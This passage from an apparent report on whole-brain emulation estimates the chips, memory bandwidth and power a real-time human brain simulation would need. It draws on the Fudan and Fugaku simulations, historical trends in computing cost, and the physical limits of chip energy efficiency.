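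Emulation requires fast memory as well as enough of it. An H100 reads about 3.3 terabytes per second, so it can read its whole memory about 40 times a second. The B200 reads faster but has more memory, so its rate is about the same. A simulation that updates every synapse every 0.1 milliseconds has to go through all of its data 10,000 times a second, which is about 250 times as often as either chip can read its full memory.

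Engineers could get around this by spreading the data over many more chips. A model with 2 petabytes of data would fit on 25,000 H100s, but reading all of it 10,000 times a second would take about six million, costing $180 billion. The arithmetic of the five-compartment model needs only 210,000 H100s. For a conventional program, memory speed is therefore a far bigger obstacle than arithmetic speed.

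Event-driven programming removes most of this obstacle. A simple dynamic synapse recovers between spikes along a known curve, so when the next spike arrives, the program can calculate the synapse's state in one step from the elapsed time. If each neuron fires once a second, the program reads each synapse once a second instead of 10,000 times.

But the reads become scattered, and chips read memory fastest in long unbroken stretches. If scattered reading is ten times slower, an H100 with a full memory can still read each synapse about four times a second. That is enough for neurons that fire once a second, but not for a model whose neurons fire seven times a second.

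Event-driven programming cannot shrink the data. An idle synapse still takes up memory because the program may need it at any moment, so the number of chips depends mostly on how much data they must hold. The five-compartment neurons still need continuous updates, at roughly 3 × 10¹⁷ to 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. 4,500 to 7,500 H100s could handle that computation, but storing 1 to 3 petabytes takes 12,500 to 37,500.

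Some researchers build chips specifically for event-driven models. Zanichelli and colleagues mention Hala Point, an Intel system at Sandia National Laboratories with 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. A human brain has 75 times as many neurons and more than 3,000 times as many synapses. The synapse gap is larger because Hala Point has only about 110 synapses per neuron.

The chips also have to communicate. A neuron on one chip sends spikes to neurons on many others, and no chip can safely move far ahead until it has received the spikes that affect its own neurons. To keep up with real time at steps of 0.1 milliseconds, thousands of chips have to calculate, exchange spikes and wait for the slowest chip within each step. Adding chips reduces the calculation each one does, but not the time a message takes to cross the building.

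The brain's own delays make communication between chips a little easier. A spike may take a millisecond or more to travel between distant regions, so chips that hold those regions can exchange spikes in batches. Communication is still a serious problem in practice. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis in which Cremonesi and colleagues found that memory speed and communication delays were key bottlenecks for every type of neuron simulation they studied. Memory speed and communication delays have also improved more slowly than arithmetic speed.

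### Chips per emulation

Schons estimates that simulating a human brain would take about 20,000 graphics chips, against about 20 for a mouse. He puts the computing requirement at about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, but 20,000 H100s deliver only 1.3 × 10¹⁸ with their ordinary circuits. Their combined memory of 1.6 petabytes falls within his range of 1 to 3. His estimate therefore makes most sense as the number of chips needed to hold the data, and he warns that they would spend most of their time moving it around.

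The 2026 forum post reaches a similar number with a more explicit calculation. In its largely AI-written appendices, the author estimates that a real-time emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100-class chips, which would cost $300 million to $1.2 billion at $30,000 each. The calculation assumes an event-driven program and, unlike the cases in the 2025 report, sets aside memory for long-term learning.

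This is one person's calculation, and two of its assumptions may make the result too optimistic. The lower and middle estimates assume that engineers can delete many of the weakest synapses, up to 90% of them in the most favourable case, without changing how the brain behaves. Nobody has shown this for a detailed brain model. The post also assumes 170 trillion synapses, or about 2,000 per neuron. With 5,000 per neuron, the upper estimate would rise from 40,000 chips to about 100,000, and the cost to $3 billion.

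The post's agreement with Schons also adds little support, because its author relied mainly on the report that Schons led. The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, wrote in May 2026 that a human emulation would need something like an entire data centre. One of its scientists, Anton Arkhipov, also worked on the Schons report. These are all estimates, since nobody has written a program that emulates a human brain.

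These estimates also cover only the computation needed to run a finished model, not to tune it to match recordings. Zanichelli and colleagues think tuning could take a very large amount of computation, but they found too little evidence to estimate how much.

### The Fudan simulation

Real programs can run far below their hardware's theoretical speed, as the Fudan University simulation of 86 billion neurons did. *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports that the model had 47.8 trillion synapses and ran on 14,012 chips with a total of 224 terabytes of memory, or less than five bytes per synapse.

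The often-quoted speed of 1/120 of real time applies only when the model's neurons fire 30 times a second on average. A simulated second took 79 seconds to run at 15 spikes a second and 65 seconds at seven. More than quadrupling the firing rate, from seven to 30 spikes a second, less than doubled the running time, so a large part of the computation must have been the same however active the neurons were.

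The necessary arithmetic can account for very little of that time. At seven spikes a second, the model's synapses pass on about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ spikes per simulated second. If each of these takes ten operations, and each neuron takes another 50 at every one-millisecond step, the total is about 8 × 10¹⁵ operations for each simulated second. At its theoretical speed of 1.26 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the cluster could have done them in 0.06 seconds, about a thousandth of the time it took.

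Lu and colleagues blame memory and communication. Each chip could read its own memory at a terabyte per second, but four chips shared a network link that carried at most 25 gigabytes per second. In practice, the chips sent only about one gigabyte per second between machines. Even while calculating, they ran at less than 2% of their theoretical speed, because spikes arrive from scattered neurons and the chips had to collect data from all over their memory.

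The group tried to reduce the traffic by placing strongly connected neurons on the same chip and balancing the load between chips. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022), a related paper on the same platform, adds a routing scheme that passes spikes between chips in two stages. These measures helped, but the brain's wiring still limited how much they could reduce the traffic.

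In a smaller experiment, Lu and colleagues ran 15 billion neurons on 1,000 chips, first with realistic long-range wiring and then with an artificial pattern in which each small region connected only to two neighbours. The artificial brain ran much faster, even though it had as many neurons and synapses. A simulation's size alone is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to run.

The model also leaves out a great deal. It uses point neurons, and its one-millisecond time steps are ten times longer than those assumed for the five-compartment model. It has no learning rule or neuromodulators. Neurons in the cortex and nearby regions have an average of 1,000 incoming synapses each, and those in the cerebellum and brainstem have 100. These averages give the total of 47.8 trillion synapses only if about half the neurons are in the first group. In a real brain, the cerebellum alone has about 80%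 of the neurons, according to the paper.

Most of the wiring in Lu and colleagues' model is invented. The team used scans of one member's brain, divided into cubes three millimetres wide. A typical cube of cortex contains more than 800,000 model neurons. The team could estimate from the scans how strongly one cube connects to another, but not which neurons connect, so the program chose those connections at random within limits set by the scans.

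The group also did not measure how individual neurons behave. The model has more than ten trillion adjustable numbers, far too many to set one by one, so the researchers assumed that the values for neurons of the same type in the same small population follow a shared distribution. To estimate these distributions, they adjusted a smaller model of 0.2 billion neurons until its activity matched a brain scan. They then used the distributions to set the values in the full model.

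Zanichelli and colleagues report that the fitted model's activity correlated with the scans at 0.75 across the cortex. This is fairly weak evidence that the model simulates a brain realistically, because they had tuned it to match such scans, and each measurement in a scan averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons.

The run still gives a rough measure of the hardware gap. A machine like Fudan's would have to be 65 to 119 times faster to reach real time, which corresponds to a theoretical speed of 0.8 × 10¹⁹ to 1.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. That is four to eight times what $1 billion of chips delivers in 2026, and the model has only about a ninth of the synapses it would have at 5,000 per neuron. The table's multiplier of 0.5 for point neurons is much too optimistic for software of this kind. Better programs and chips with faster connections would narrow the gap, but nobody has yet shown how much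 they would help at this scale.

Another way to reduce computation is to keep the number of synapses per neuron high but simulate fewer neurons. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* describes a model with about 12,000 synapses per neuron but only 3.5 million neurons. The model represents each area in one half of the cortex by a patch about a millimetre across. Its local circuits are much denser than those in Fudan's model, but it includes only a tiny fraction of the brain.

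### The mouse cortex on Fugaku

The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku has run a model with far fewer neurons than Fudan's, but each neuron is much more detailed. The University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025) describes a simulation of a whole mouse cortex with almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 regions. Researchers at the university and the Allen Institute built it from databases of mouse cells and of the connections between regions.

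The program divides each model neuron's branches into many compartments and calculates the voltage and the flow of charged atoms in each. This puts the model at about the roadmap's electrophysiology level, though probably with far fewer than 10,000 compartments per neuron. According to the news article *Fugaku supercomputer powers detailed mouse brain simulation*, simulating one second of brain activity took up to 32 seconds.

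The detail takes a lot of computing power. Lu and colleagues describe a much earlier IBM simulation of a mouse-sized cortex, with eight million point neurons and 50 billion synapses, which took ten seconds per simulated second on 4,096 processors. Fugaku, which has 158,976 computing nodes with many processor cores each, simulated about the same number of neurons with half as many synapses and ran three times more slowly.

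The Fugaku model leaves out neuromodulators, detailed sensory input and the synaptic changes that allow learning. It also leaves out the mouse's brain outside the cortex. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* shows the cortex in a resting state, so the run doesn't test whether the model can see, move or make a decision. The model isn't a copy of a particular mouse, because the databases describe types of cells and pathways between regions, not every connection in one animal.

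Arkhipov calls the simulation a technical milestone and expects much larger models to follow. A human brain has about 9,000 times as many neurons as the model, and running in real time would require up to 32 times the simulation's speed. If the work grew in proportion to the number of neurons, emulating a human brain would take nearly 300,000 machines like Fugaku. Together they would perform about 10²³ FLOP/s, some 60,000 times what $1 billion of chips delivers in 2026.

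That is more than ten times the table's gap for electrophysiology. The extrapolation is crude. It could be too high, because software written for newer chips might use them far more efficiently than this program used Fugaku. It could also be too low, because the model has fewer than 3,000 synapses per neuron, human neurons have more elaborate branches than a mouse's, and communication between so many machines would probably slow them down.

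## Have past computing trends delivered a hundredfold gain in thirty years?

The amount of computing a dollar buys grew at least ten-thousandfold in every thirty-year period from 1945 to 2022, and about six millionfold in the best one. But growth has slowed since about 2005. At the rates of 2015 to 2022, it would grow a few hundredfold in thirty years for graphics chips and less than threefold for ordinary processors. Memory and the links between chips, which limit brain simulations more than arithmetic does, have sped up fast enough for a hundredfold gain in thirty years, but not a millionfold one.

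### Measure by measure

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) contains the longest record of computing speed and cost, covering 253 devices from nineteenth-century calculators to the personal computers of 2006. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extends the record to 2022 for ordinary processors and adds graphics chips, using data on those chips from the research institute Epoch AI.

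Both works express growth in logarithms, which are easy to misread. Nordhaus uses natural logarithms, so his rate of 50.7% a year means that what a dollar buys grows by 66% each year (a factor of e^0.507). Over thirty years it grows by a factor of e^(30 × 0.507), or about 4 million. Treating 50.7% as ordinary yearly growth would give a factor of 220,000. Coyle and Hampton use logarithms to base 10, so their decline of 1.4% a year in the cost of processors means that what a dollar buys grows by 3.3% a year.

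Other sources measure different things. Koh and Magee, two engineers at MIT, tracked how well machines store, transmit and process information over more than a century. Their 2008 paper, *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, summarises their earlier results as growth of 19% to 37% a year. The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers by how fast they solve a large set of equations. AI Impacts estimated that the most arithmetic a given sum could buy grew tenfold every 10 to 16 years. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 computers built for AI. The main source for memory and the links between chips is *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024). The blog Shape of Code has a separate estimate for memory.

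The last column of the table assumes that each rate holds for thirty years, even where the data cover a shorter period.

| Measure | Source | Period | Doubling time (years) | Thirty-year gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar | Nordhaus | 1945–2006 | 1.5 | 730,000 |
| Computing per dollar | Nordhaus | 1969–2005 | 1.4 | 4 million |
| Information technology | Koh and Magee | Over a century, to the mid-2000s | 2.2 to 4.0 | 180 to 13,000 |
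| Ordinary processors, per dollar | Coyle and Hampton | 2000–2022 | 3.4 | 490 |
| Ordinary processors, per dollar | Coyle and Hampton | 2015–2022 | 21 | 2.6 |
| Graphics chips, per dollar | Coyle and Hampton | 2006–2022 | 2.6 | 3,000 |
| Graphics chips, per dollar | Coyle and Hampton | 2015–2022 | 3.7 | 280 |
| Cheapest arithmetic, per dollar | AI Impacts | 2011–2017 | 3.0 to 4.8 | 75 to 1,000 |
| AI supercomputers, per dollar | Pilz and colleagues | 2019–2025 | 3.0 | 1,000 |
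| AI supercomputers, total speed | Pilz and colleagues | 2019–2025 | 0.75 | 10¹² |
| Fastest supercomputer, total speed | TOP500 | 1993–2024 | 1.3 | 13 million |
| Peak arithmetic of server hardware | Gholami and colleagues | About 20 years | 1.3 | 14 million |
| Memory bandwidth | Gholami and colleagues | About 20 years | 2.9 | 1,200 |
| Memory bandwidth | Shape of Code | 1991–2009 | 2.6 | 2,600 |
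| Links between chips | Gholami and colleagues | About 20 years | 4.1 | 160 |

Only four rows reach a millionfold gain: Nordhaus's figure for 1969 to 2005, the two for the total speed of supercomputers, and the peak arithmetic of server hardware. Graphics chips, memory and links all exceed a hundredfold. Ordinary processors since 2015 fall far short of a hundredfold, and the slow end of AI Impacts' range falls slightly short.

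### From adding machines to personal computers

Nordhaus measured speed relative to a person working by hand. Someone who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80 has a speed of one. For later machines he used more demanding tests and chained the results together. To check whether errors had built up along the chain, his colleague Ray Fair ran a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a personal computer. The machine was 470 billion times as fast as a person by this direct test and 410 billion times as fast by the chained index, a very small difference for a comparison across twelve orders of magnitude.

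Before the Second World War, the cost of computing fell by less than 1% a year. Nordhaus gives a separate rate for each decade after 1945. Compounding these rates over thirty years gives a gain of about 240,000-fold from 1945 to 1975, 23,000-fold from 1955 to 1985, 550,000-fold from 1965 to 1995 and 6.4 million-fold from 1975 to 2005. The gains vary so much mainly because progress was slow from 1975 to 1985 and exceptionally fast over the next decade.

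Part of the last and largest gain came from a change in the kind of computer people bought. Between the 1970s and 2000–2006, the median computer in the data became about 11,000 times faster, while the cost of a calculation fell by a factor of 4.3 million. The cost fell further than speed rose because the median computer also became nearly 400 times cheaper, as mass-produced personal computers replaced much larger machines. Buyers did benefit from this switch, but the industry could make it only once.

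The measured growth rate also depends on the choice of test. On the WorldBench tests, computing speed per dollar grew at a logarithmic rate of 52% a year from 1992 to 2002, compared with 62% in Nordhaus's own index. Over thirty years, that difference of ten percentage points compounds to a factor of 20.

Official price statistics suggest much slower progress. According to Nordhaus, the American government's price index for computers fell from 1969 to 2004 by 18.7% a year in his table and 23% a year in his text. Those rates would mean a gain of between 270-fold and 1,000-fold over thirty years. He thinks the index shows slower progress partly because people buy computers for more than computing. In late 2005, an $809 Dell contained a processor worth $218, and the rest of the price paid for things like drives, ports and software. An emulation project would mostly buy chips, so the official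 index is probably a poor guide to its costs.

Koh and Magee's rates are lower than Nordhaus's because they average over more than a century, including the slow decades before 1945. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, reanalysed the same data and found that doubling times had shortened for all six measures, so a constant growth rate didn't fit any of them. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, also found that a single exponential fitted to these data grows much more slowly than computing did after 2000.

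The fastest recent rate is not necessarily the right one to use. Nagy and colleagues' data end in the mid-2000s, around the time growth started to slow. Their main curve also reaches infinite speed on a finite date, so it cannot hold indefinitely. They found that two periods of steady growth with a break between them fit about as well, but Sandberg warns that anyone free to choose where one trend stops and the next begins can get nearly any rate of progress.

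The idea of a millionfold gain in thirty years probably comes largely from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a steady rate. In the popular version, the number doubles every 18 months, which gives a millionfold gain over thirty years. But Nagy and colleagues note that Gordon Moore first predicted a doubling every year and then revised it to every two years. Doubling every two years gives only a 33,000-fold gain.

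The investor Steve Jurvetson is much more optimistic. He claimed on steve.blog in 2021 that computation per dollar had doubled every year for 35 years, which would mean a billionfold gain in thirty. His chart follows the best machine of each period, and the latest machines are chips designed for neural networks. Google hadn't published the cost or exact speed of its chips, so he had to estimate where they belonged on the chart. Most of the neural-network chips' extra speed comes from the kind of dense arithmetic that a brain model can't use, so the billionfold figure has little bearing on emulation.

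### The slowdown after 2005

Until about 2004, engineers could fit more transistors into the same area of chip without using more power. After that, faster chips began to overheat, so manufacturers mostly stopped raising the clock speed, which sets how quickly a processor moves through its steps, and put several processor cores on each chip instead. The National Academies' *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) warned that programs running as a single sequence of steps had entered "a new era of modest improvement".

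Coyle and Hampton used two kinds of test, one that times a single task and one that counts how many tasks a machine can finish in a given time. In tests with whole numbers, a dollar bought about 530 times as much performance in 2022 as in 2000 when machines ran many tasks, but only 22 times as much when they ran one. At those average rates, the gain over thirty years would be 5,200-fold for many tasks and 68-fold for one.

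This difference matters for emulation because extra cores make it easy to run more emulations side by side, but they speed up a single emulation only if its program can divide the work between them. Brain models divide up much better than most programs because neurons work in parallel. But neurons also have to exchange spikes, so the gain for a brain model would probably be somewhere between the two figures.

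Averaged over all the tests, the gain for ordinary processors was about 94-fold from 2000 to 2022. Nordhaus's rates imply a gain of about 190-fold from 1992 to 2000. Multiplying the two gives roughly 18,000-fold for 1992 to 2022. This is only approximate because Nordhaus priced whole computers, while Coyle and Hampton priced chips.

Most of the recent slowdown came after 2015. On one test, which measured single tasks with decimal numbers, the cost of computing rose by about 15% a year. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and shortages during the pandemic may have pushed up prices, although the slowdown started before the pandemic.

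Graphics chips have done much better. The computing power a dollar buys grew by about 39% a year from 2006 to 2015 and by 21% a year from 2015 to 2022, an average of about 30%. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis of AI chips also found growth of about 30% a year, which would give a 2,600-fold gain over thirty years. AI Impacts' estimate looks pessimistic next to these averages, but the rate after 2015 would give a 280-fold gain over the same period, which is within the estimate's range.

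The later rate is quite uncertain. Coyle and Hampton's 95% confidence interval for 2015 to 2022 corresponds to a thirty-year gain of between 31-fold and 2,500-fold, so these seven years of data are not enough to establish that graphics chips are still on course for a hundredfold gain.

They also combined both kinds of chip into one index, but without sales figures they had to assume how quickly buyers switched to graphics chips. Extending the 2015 to 2022 rates over thirty years gives a 3.6-fold gain if the switch was slow and about a 300-fold gain if it was fast. An emulation project could choose graphics chips, so the trend for graphics chips alone is more useful than the combined index.

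### Better technology and bigger budgets

A new supercomputer may break the speed record because its chips are better or because its owner bought more of them. Its speed is the money spent multiplied by the speed per dollar, so the number of doublings in record speed is the number of doublings in spending plus the number in speed per dollar.

During the AI boom, most of the growth in the speed of leading AI supercomputers has come from higher spending. Pilz and colleagues found that their speed doubled every nine months from 2019 to 2025, while the cost of their hardware doubled every year. Speed therefore doubled 1.33 times a year, and spending accounts for one of those doublings. The remaining third of a doubling came from improvement in speed per dollar, which therefore doubled every three years.

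Over thirty years, the first rate would produce a trillionfold gain and the last a thousandfold gain. Increased spending would have to supply the remaining factor of a billion. The leading system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, cost about $7 billion, and a billion times that is tens of thousands of times the world's yearly economic output.

Performance gains in traditional supercomputers have relied less on rising budgets. According to Nordhaus, the fastest machine on the TOP500 list performed 5.97 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s in June 1993 and 2.806 × 10¹⁴ in November 2006. El Capitan took first place in November 2024 with 1.7 × 10¹⁸, nearly 30 million times the 1993 figure. The record grew by about 88% a year from 1993 to 2006 and 62% a year from 2006 to 2024.

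On the logarithmic scale Nordhaus usually uses, supercomputers' earlier growth was 63% a year, almost the same as the 61% a year by which the cost of ordinary computing fell after 1995. This suggests that until 2006 the fastest machines improved mainly because computing became cheaper. Nordhaus gives the supercomputers' rate as 87% and says it is faster than for smaller computers, but he seems to have switched to ordinary percentages for that figure.

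Two supercomputers give a rough idea of how much of the speed gain over a longer period came from higher spending and how much from better speed per dollar. In 2002, IBM listed Blue Horizon at $50 million, with a speed of 1.7 × 10¹² FLOP/s. El Capitan is a million times faster and, at the typical price of $600 million for such machines, costs 12 times as much. Speed per dollar therefore rose about 83,000-fold in 22 years.

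That comparison overstates the technology's progress, because Blue Horizon was poor value for money. Nordhaus calculates that it cost 34 times as much per operation as a Dell personal computer of 2004. Measured from the Dell, the gain is about 2,500-fold in twenty years. Supercomputer builders probably gained a lot just by catching up with the value cheaper machines already offered.

Price-performance excludes the buyer's budget, but it still depends on what manufacturers spend on research. *Progress towards a “more useful theory” of Engineering Innovation* (Magee, 2008) reports that chip makers' research spending rose from $125 million in 1965 to $28 billion in 2004. Over the same period, turbine makers' spending rose from $150 million to $9 billion and drug companies' from $150 million to $51 billion. By Magee's measures, chips improved about ten-millionfold, turbines about tenfold and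 drugs hardly at all.

Research money alone therefore explains little of the difference. Magee suspects that it matters more whether engineers can improve and test the parts of a technology separately. His figure of a ten-millionfold gain for chips over 39 years needs some caution, because he also gives their growth as 35% a year, which would compound to only about 120,000-fold. A ten-millionfold gain would take 51% a year.

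### Memory and the links between chips

For brain simulations, higher memory bandwidth (how much data a chip can read per second) and faster links between chips matter at least as much as faster arithmetic.

Gholami and colleagues found that, over about twenty years, the peak arithmetic speed of server hardware grew 3.0-fold every two years, memory bandwidth 1.6-fold, and the bandwidth of links between chips 1.4-fold. Over thirty years, or fifteen two-year periods, these rates would multiply arithmetic speed by about 14 million (3.0¹⁵), memory bandwidth by about 1,200 (1.6¹⁵), and link bandwidth by about 160 (1.4¹⁵). A chip could then do about 12,000 times as many operations for each number it reads from memory as a chip at the start.

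Shape of Code supports the figure for memory. It fits trends to measurements of how fast about 1,000 computers, from PCs to much more expensive systems, copied data in memory. Between 1991 and 2009 the speed rose by 30% a year, slightly faster than the 26% that Gholami and colleagues' figure implies.

The parts of a program that improve most slowly soon limit its overall speed. Suppose a program spends 90% of its time on arithmetic, 9% reading memory and 1% sending messages, and does these one after another. After thirty years at the rates above, the arithmetic takes almost no time, but the program runs only about 7,000 times faster. Reading memory then takes 55% of its time and sending messages 45%.

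The Fudan simulation, which used less than a thousandth of its running time for necessary arithmetic, would gain even less. A program like that would run 160 to 1,200 times faster after thirty years, depending on how the rest of its time is divided between memory access and messages. That's still more than a hundredfold, without any gains from better programming.

But these gains are per chip or per link, and chips have also become more expensive. The table compares the V100 (released in 2017) and the H100 (2022) at rough prices of $10,000 and $30,000.

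| | V100 | H100 | Gain per chip | Gain per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special circuits (FLOP/s) | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ | 10 | 3.3 |
| Ordinary circuits (FLOP/s) | 1.5 × 10¹³ | 6.7 × 10¹³ | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 0.9 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.2 |

If gains per dollar continued at this pace for thirty years, they would reach about 1,400-fold for the special circuits, 11-fold for the ordinary ones and threefold for memory bandwidth. Most of the recent progress in arithmetic per dollar has been in the special circuits, which brain models can hardly use.

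Two chips are too few to establish a trend, and this pair probably makes progress look slower than it was. Nvidia could charge a lot for the H100 because of the AI boom, and adjusting for inflation would raise each gain per dollar by nearly a fifth. The newer B200 reads memory more than twice as fast as the H100 for about a third more money. Epoch AI's data, which show much faster progress, cover hundreds of chips, including graphics cards for games. Gaming cards cost far less per operation but have less memory and slower links. Comparing the two chips still gives some reason to doubt that ordinary arithmetic and memory bandwidth per dollar are on course for a hundredfold gain.

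The amount of memory has grown faster than the speed of reading it. In Nordhaus's data, the median computer of 2000 to 2006 had 4,000 times as much fast memory as the median computer of the 1970s and cost much less. This growth helps event-driven emulations, which need most of their chips just to hold the data.

Bandwidth figures also leave out delay, the time a single message takes to arrive. Shorter delays may matter more than extra bandwidth for a brain simulation.

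### Computing and the rest of technology

An emulation project also needs microscopes, animal experiments and skilled staff, and most technologies improve far more slowly than computing. Koh and Magee applied their method to technologies that store, transmit and convert energy, such as batteries, power lines and engines, and found growth of 3% to 13% a year. Over thirty years, those rates give a 2.4-fold to 39-fold gain, so even the fastest-improving energy technology would fall well short of a hundredfold.

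Electricity also transformed the economy, but its price relative to wages fell by only 6% a year in the half-century after its introduction, while the price of computing fell by 47% a year in the six decades after the Second World War. Nordhaus measures these rates on a logarithmic scale, so over thirty years they would make electricity six times cheaper and computing 1.3 million times cheaper.

Productivity in the economy as a whole grows even more slowly. In the mid-2000s, a typical estimate of trend growth in American output per hour of work was about 2.25% a year. At that rate, output per hour doesn't quite double in thirty years, and a hundredfold increase takes more than two centuries.

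Cheap computing has not changed productivity growth much, partly because computers make up a small share of the capital businesses use. Nordhaus estimates that computers, software and office equipment were 0.1% of America's capital stock in 1945 and only 2.3% in 2000. Productivity growth in many countries slowed from the mid-2000s, about ten years before the fall in computing prices slowed most sharply. Coyle and Hampton conclude that a lack of computing power isn't holding productivity back, and that firms also need skilled people and better organisation to use computing power well.

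## Can computing improve that much again?

Conventional chips probably have room for another hundredfold gain in energy efficiency, but not for a millionfold one. The main obstacle is that every operation on an ordinary chip turns some energy into heat, and engineers can reduce that amount only so far. To go much further, they would need a different kind of computing. The best-developed candidate, reversible computing, has so far saved about 30% of the energy in a small test.

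### Landauer's limit

The minimum energy for erasing a bit, which Carlsmith used for his upper bound, comes from a formula that the physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961:

E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 K, the limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Erasing a bit turns two possible states into one, so the second law of thermodynamics requires the surroundings to become more disordered by absorbing heat.

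Ordinary chips erase bits constantly. An AND gate, for example, takes two bits and outputs one. If the output is 0, any of three input pairs could have produced it, and the chip keeps no record of which one did.

At 700 watts, an H100's special circuits use about 0.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation on 16-bit numbers. That is about 240 million times Landauer's limit for one bit, which seems to leave plenty of room for a millionfold gain.

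But one operation erases far more than one bit. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that even a very efficient chip has to switch between 30 and 3,000 transistors to multiply two 4-bit numbers. The paper expects the energy to rise with the square of the number's length, so a 16-bit operation needs 16 times as many switches, or about 4,800 if the 4-bit operation takes 300, the geometric mean of the range. If each switch used exactly the Landauer energy, the operation would take 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules. That is 50,000 times less than on the H100, which falls short of a million-fold improvement.

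Cooling the chip lowers the limit but doesn't help much. Sandberg points out that going from 300 K to 3 K gains only a factor of 100, and the refrigerator needs energy too. TechRadar's *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* describes a superconducting memory bit that, by its inventors' estimate, works at about five times Landauer's limit at 4.2 K. An ideal refrigerator would use about 70 joules to remove each joule of heat at that temperature. With refrigeration included, the bit would use about five times the room-temperature limit, so cooling provides no net benefit. The estimate also rests partly on simulations, and one of the paper's three reviewers opposed publication.

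### The limits of conventional chips

Real chips will run out of room well before they reach Landauer's limit. A transistor that held its state with so little energy would flip at random, and Ho and colleagues think that reliable storage takes 10 to 100 times more. Chips also have to charge the wires between transistors. The energy this takes per operation is

E = C × L × N × V²

where C is the wire's capacitance per metre, L the average length of a wire, N the number of wires charged and V the voltage. Capacitance per metre has hardly changed in 15 years. Lowering the voltage helps most, because the energy falls with its square, and going from today's 0.7 volts to 0.2 would save a factor of 12. Below about 0.2 volts, transistors leak so much current that the saving tends to disappear.

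Ho and colleagues gave each quantity a plausible range, drew values at random and added together the energy used by switches and wires. The typical result was a maximum of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, or 2.9 × 10¹⁴ sixteen-bit ones. The sixteen-bit figure is 207 times what the H100 achieves.

The uncertainty is large. One standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five, so the range is roughly 40-fold to 1,000-fold. If the distribution is roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the remaining room for improvement has about a two-in-three chance of exceeding a hundredfold. A millionfold gain is more than five standard deviations above the central estimate. These odds are only rough because they depend on ranges that the researchers chose by judgement.

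More recent work gives both lower and higher figures. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the floor for conventional chips at around 100 femtojoules per operation (a femtojoule is a thousandth of a picojoule), only seven times below the H100, whereas Ho and colleagues' limit is equivalent to 3.4 femtojoules for a 16-bit operation. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) sets a target of 1 to 100 femtojoules, 100 to 10,000 times below today's systems, but that target is for new devices that don't work like digital transistors.

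The energy limit could matter within thirty years. Ho and colleagues report that the energy efficiency of graphics chips has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that rate, a hundredfold gain would take about 18 years and a 207-fold gain about 21 years. Without a limit, efficiency would improve about 2,200-fold in thirty years.

### Transistors, factories and electricity

Transistors can still shrink, though the industry expects slow progress. In its 2022 roadmap, which Ho and colleagues cite, the spacing between transistor gates falls from 48 nanometres to 38 by 2037. If the spacing shrinks equally in both directions, 1.6 times as many transistors will fit in the same area. Ho and colleagues think that transistors as narrow as 2.5 to 15 nanometres may be possible, which would allow 10 to 370 times as many. Manufacturers can also stack transistors in layers, but each layer adds heat that has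 to escape through the same surface.

The cost of factories could stop progress before physics does. In March 2025 the chip maker TSMC raised its planned investment in Arizona to $165 billion, to pay for six chip factories, two packaging plants and a research centre. This doesn't make each chip expensive as long as the factories sell enormous numbers of them. But an emulation project would buy far too few chips to pay for a new generation, so it would depend on demand from others, at present mainly AI companies. There is no obvious way to express this risk as a multiplier.

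Electricity limits how many emulations the world could run more than whether it could run one. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, applies Ho and colleagues' limit to 1% of the energy the Earth gives off each year and gets a ceiling of 2 × 10³⁸ operations a year, or about 6 × 10³⁰ a second. This is more than enough for any of the roadmap's levels down to the states of protein complexes, but about a trillion times too little to simulate single molecules.

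### The power an emulation would draw

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Simulating one on today's hardware would take megawatts, even with simple neurons.

The best evidence comes from a benchmark that represents the tissue under about one square millimetre of cortical surface, with 77,169 point neurons and 300 million synapses. Researchers calculate the energy used per synaptic event, which is one spike arriving at one synapse. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 nanojoules per event on four Graphcore AI chips, with neurons firing 3.2 times a second on average.

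A whole brain with 86 billion neurons and 5,000 synapses per neuron would have 1.4 × 10¹⁵ synaptic events per second at that firing rate. At 13 nanojoules per event, an emulation would draw 18 megawatts, 900,000 times as much as a real brain.

The table compares this with estimates for H100s at their full 700 watts. Where it starts from a FLOP/s requirement, it assumes ordinary arithmetic.

| Real-time emulation | Power today | After a hundredfold gain | Power today ÷ 20 watts |
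|---|---|---|---|
| Point neurons, arithmetic only (10¹⁸ FLOP/s) | 10 megawatts | 100 kilowatts | 500,000 |
| Schons's estimate of 20,000 chips | 14 megawatts | 140 kilowatts | 700,000 |
| Graphcore benchmark, scaled up | 18 megawatts | 180 kilowatts | 900,000 |
| Five compartments (1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s) | 150 megawatts | 1.5 megawatts | 7 million |
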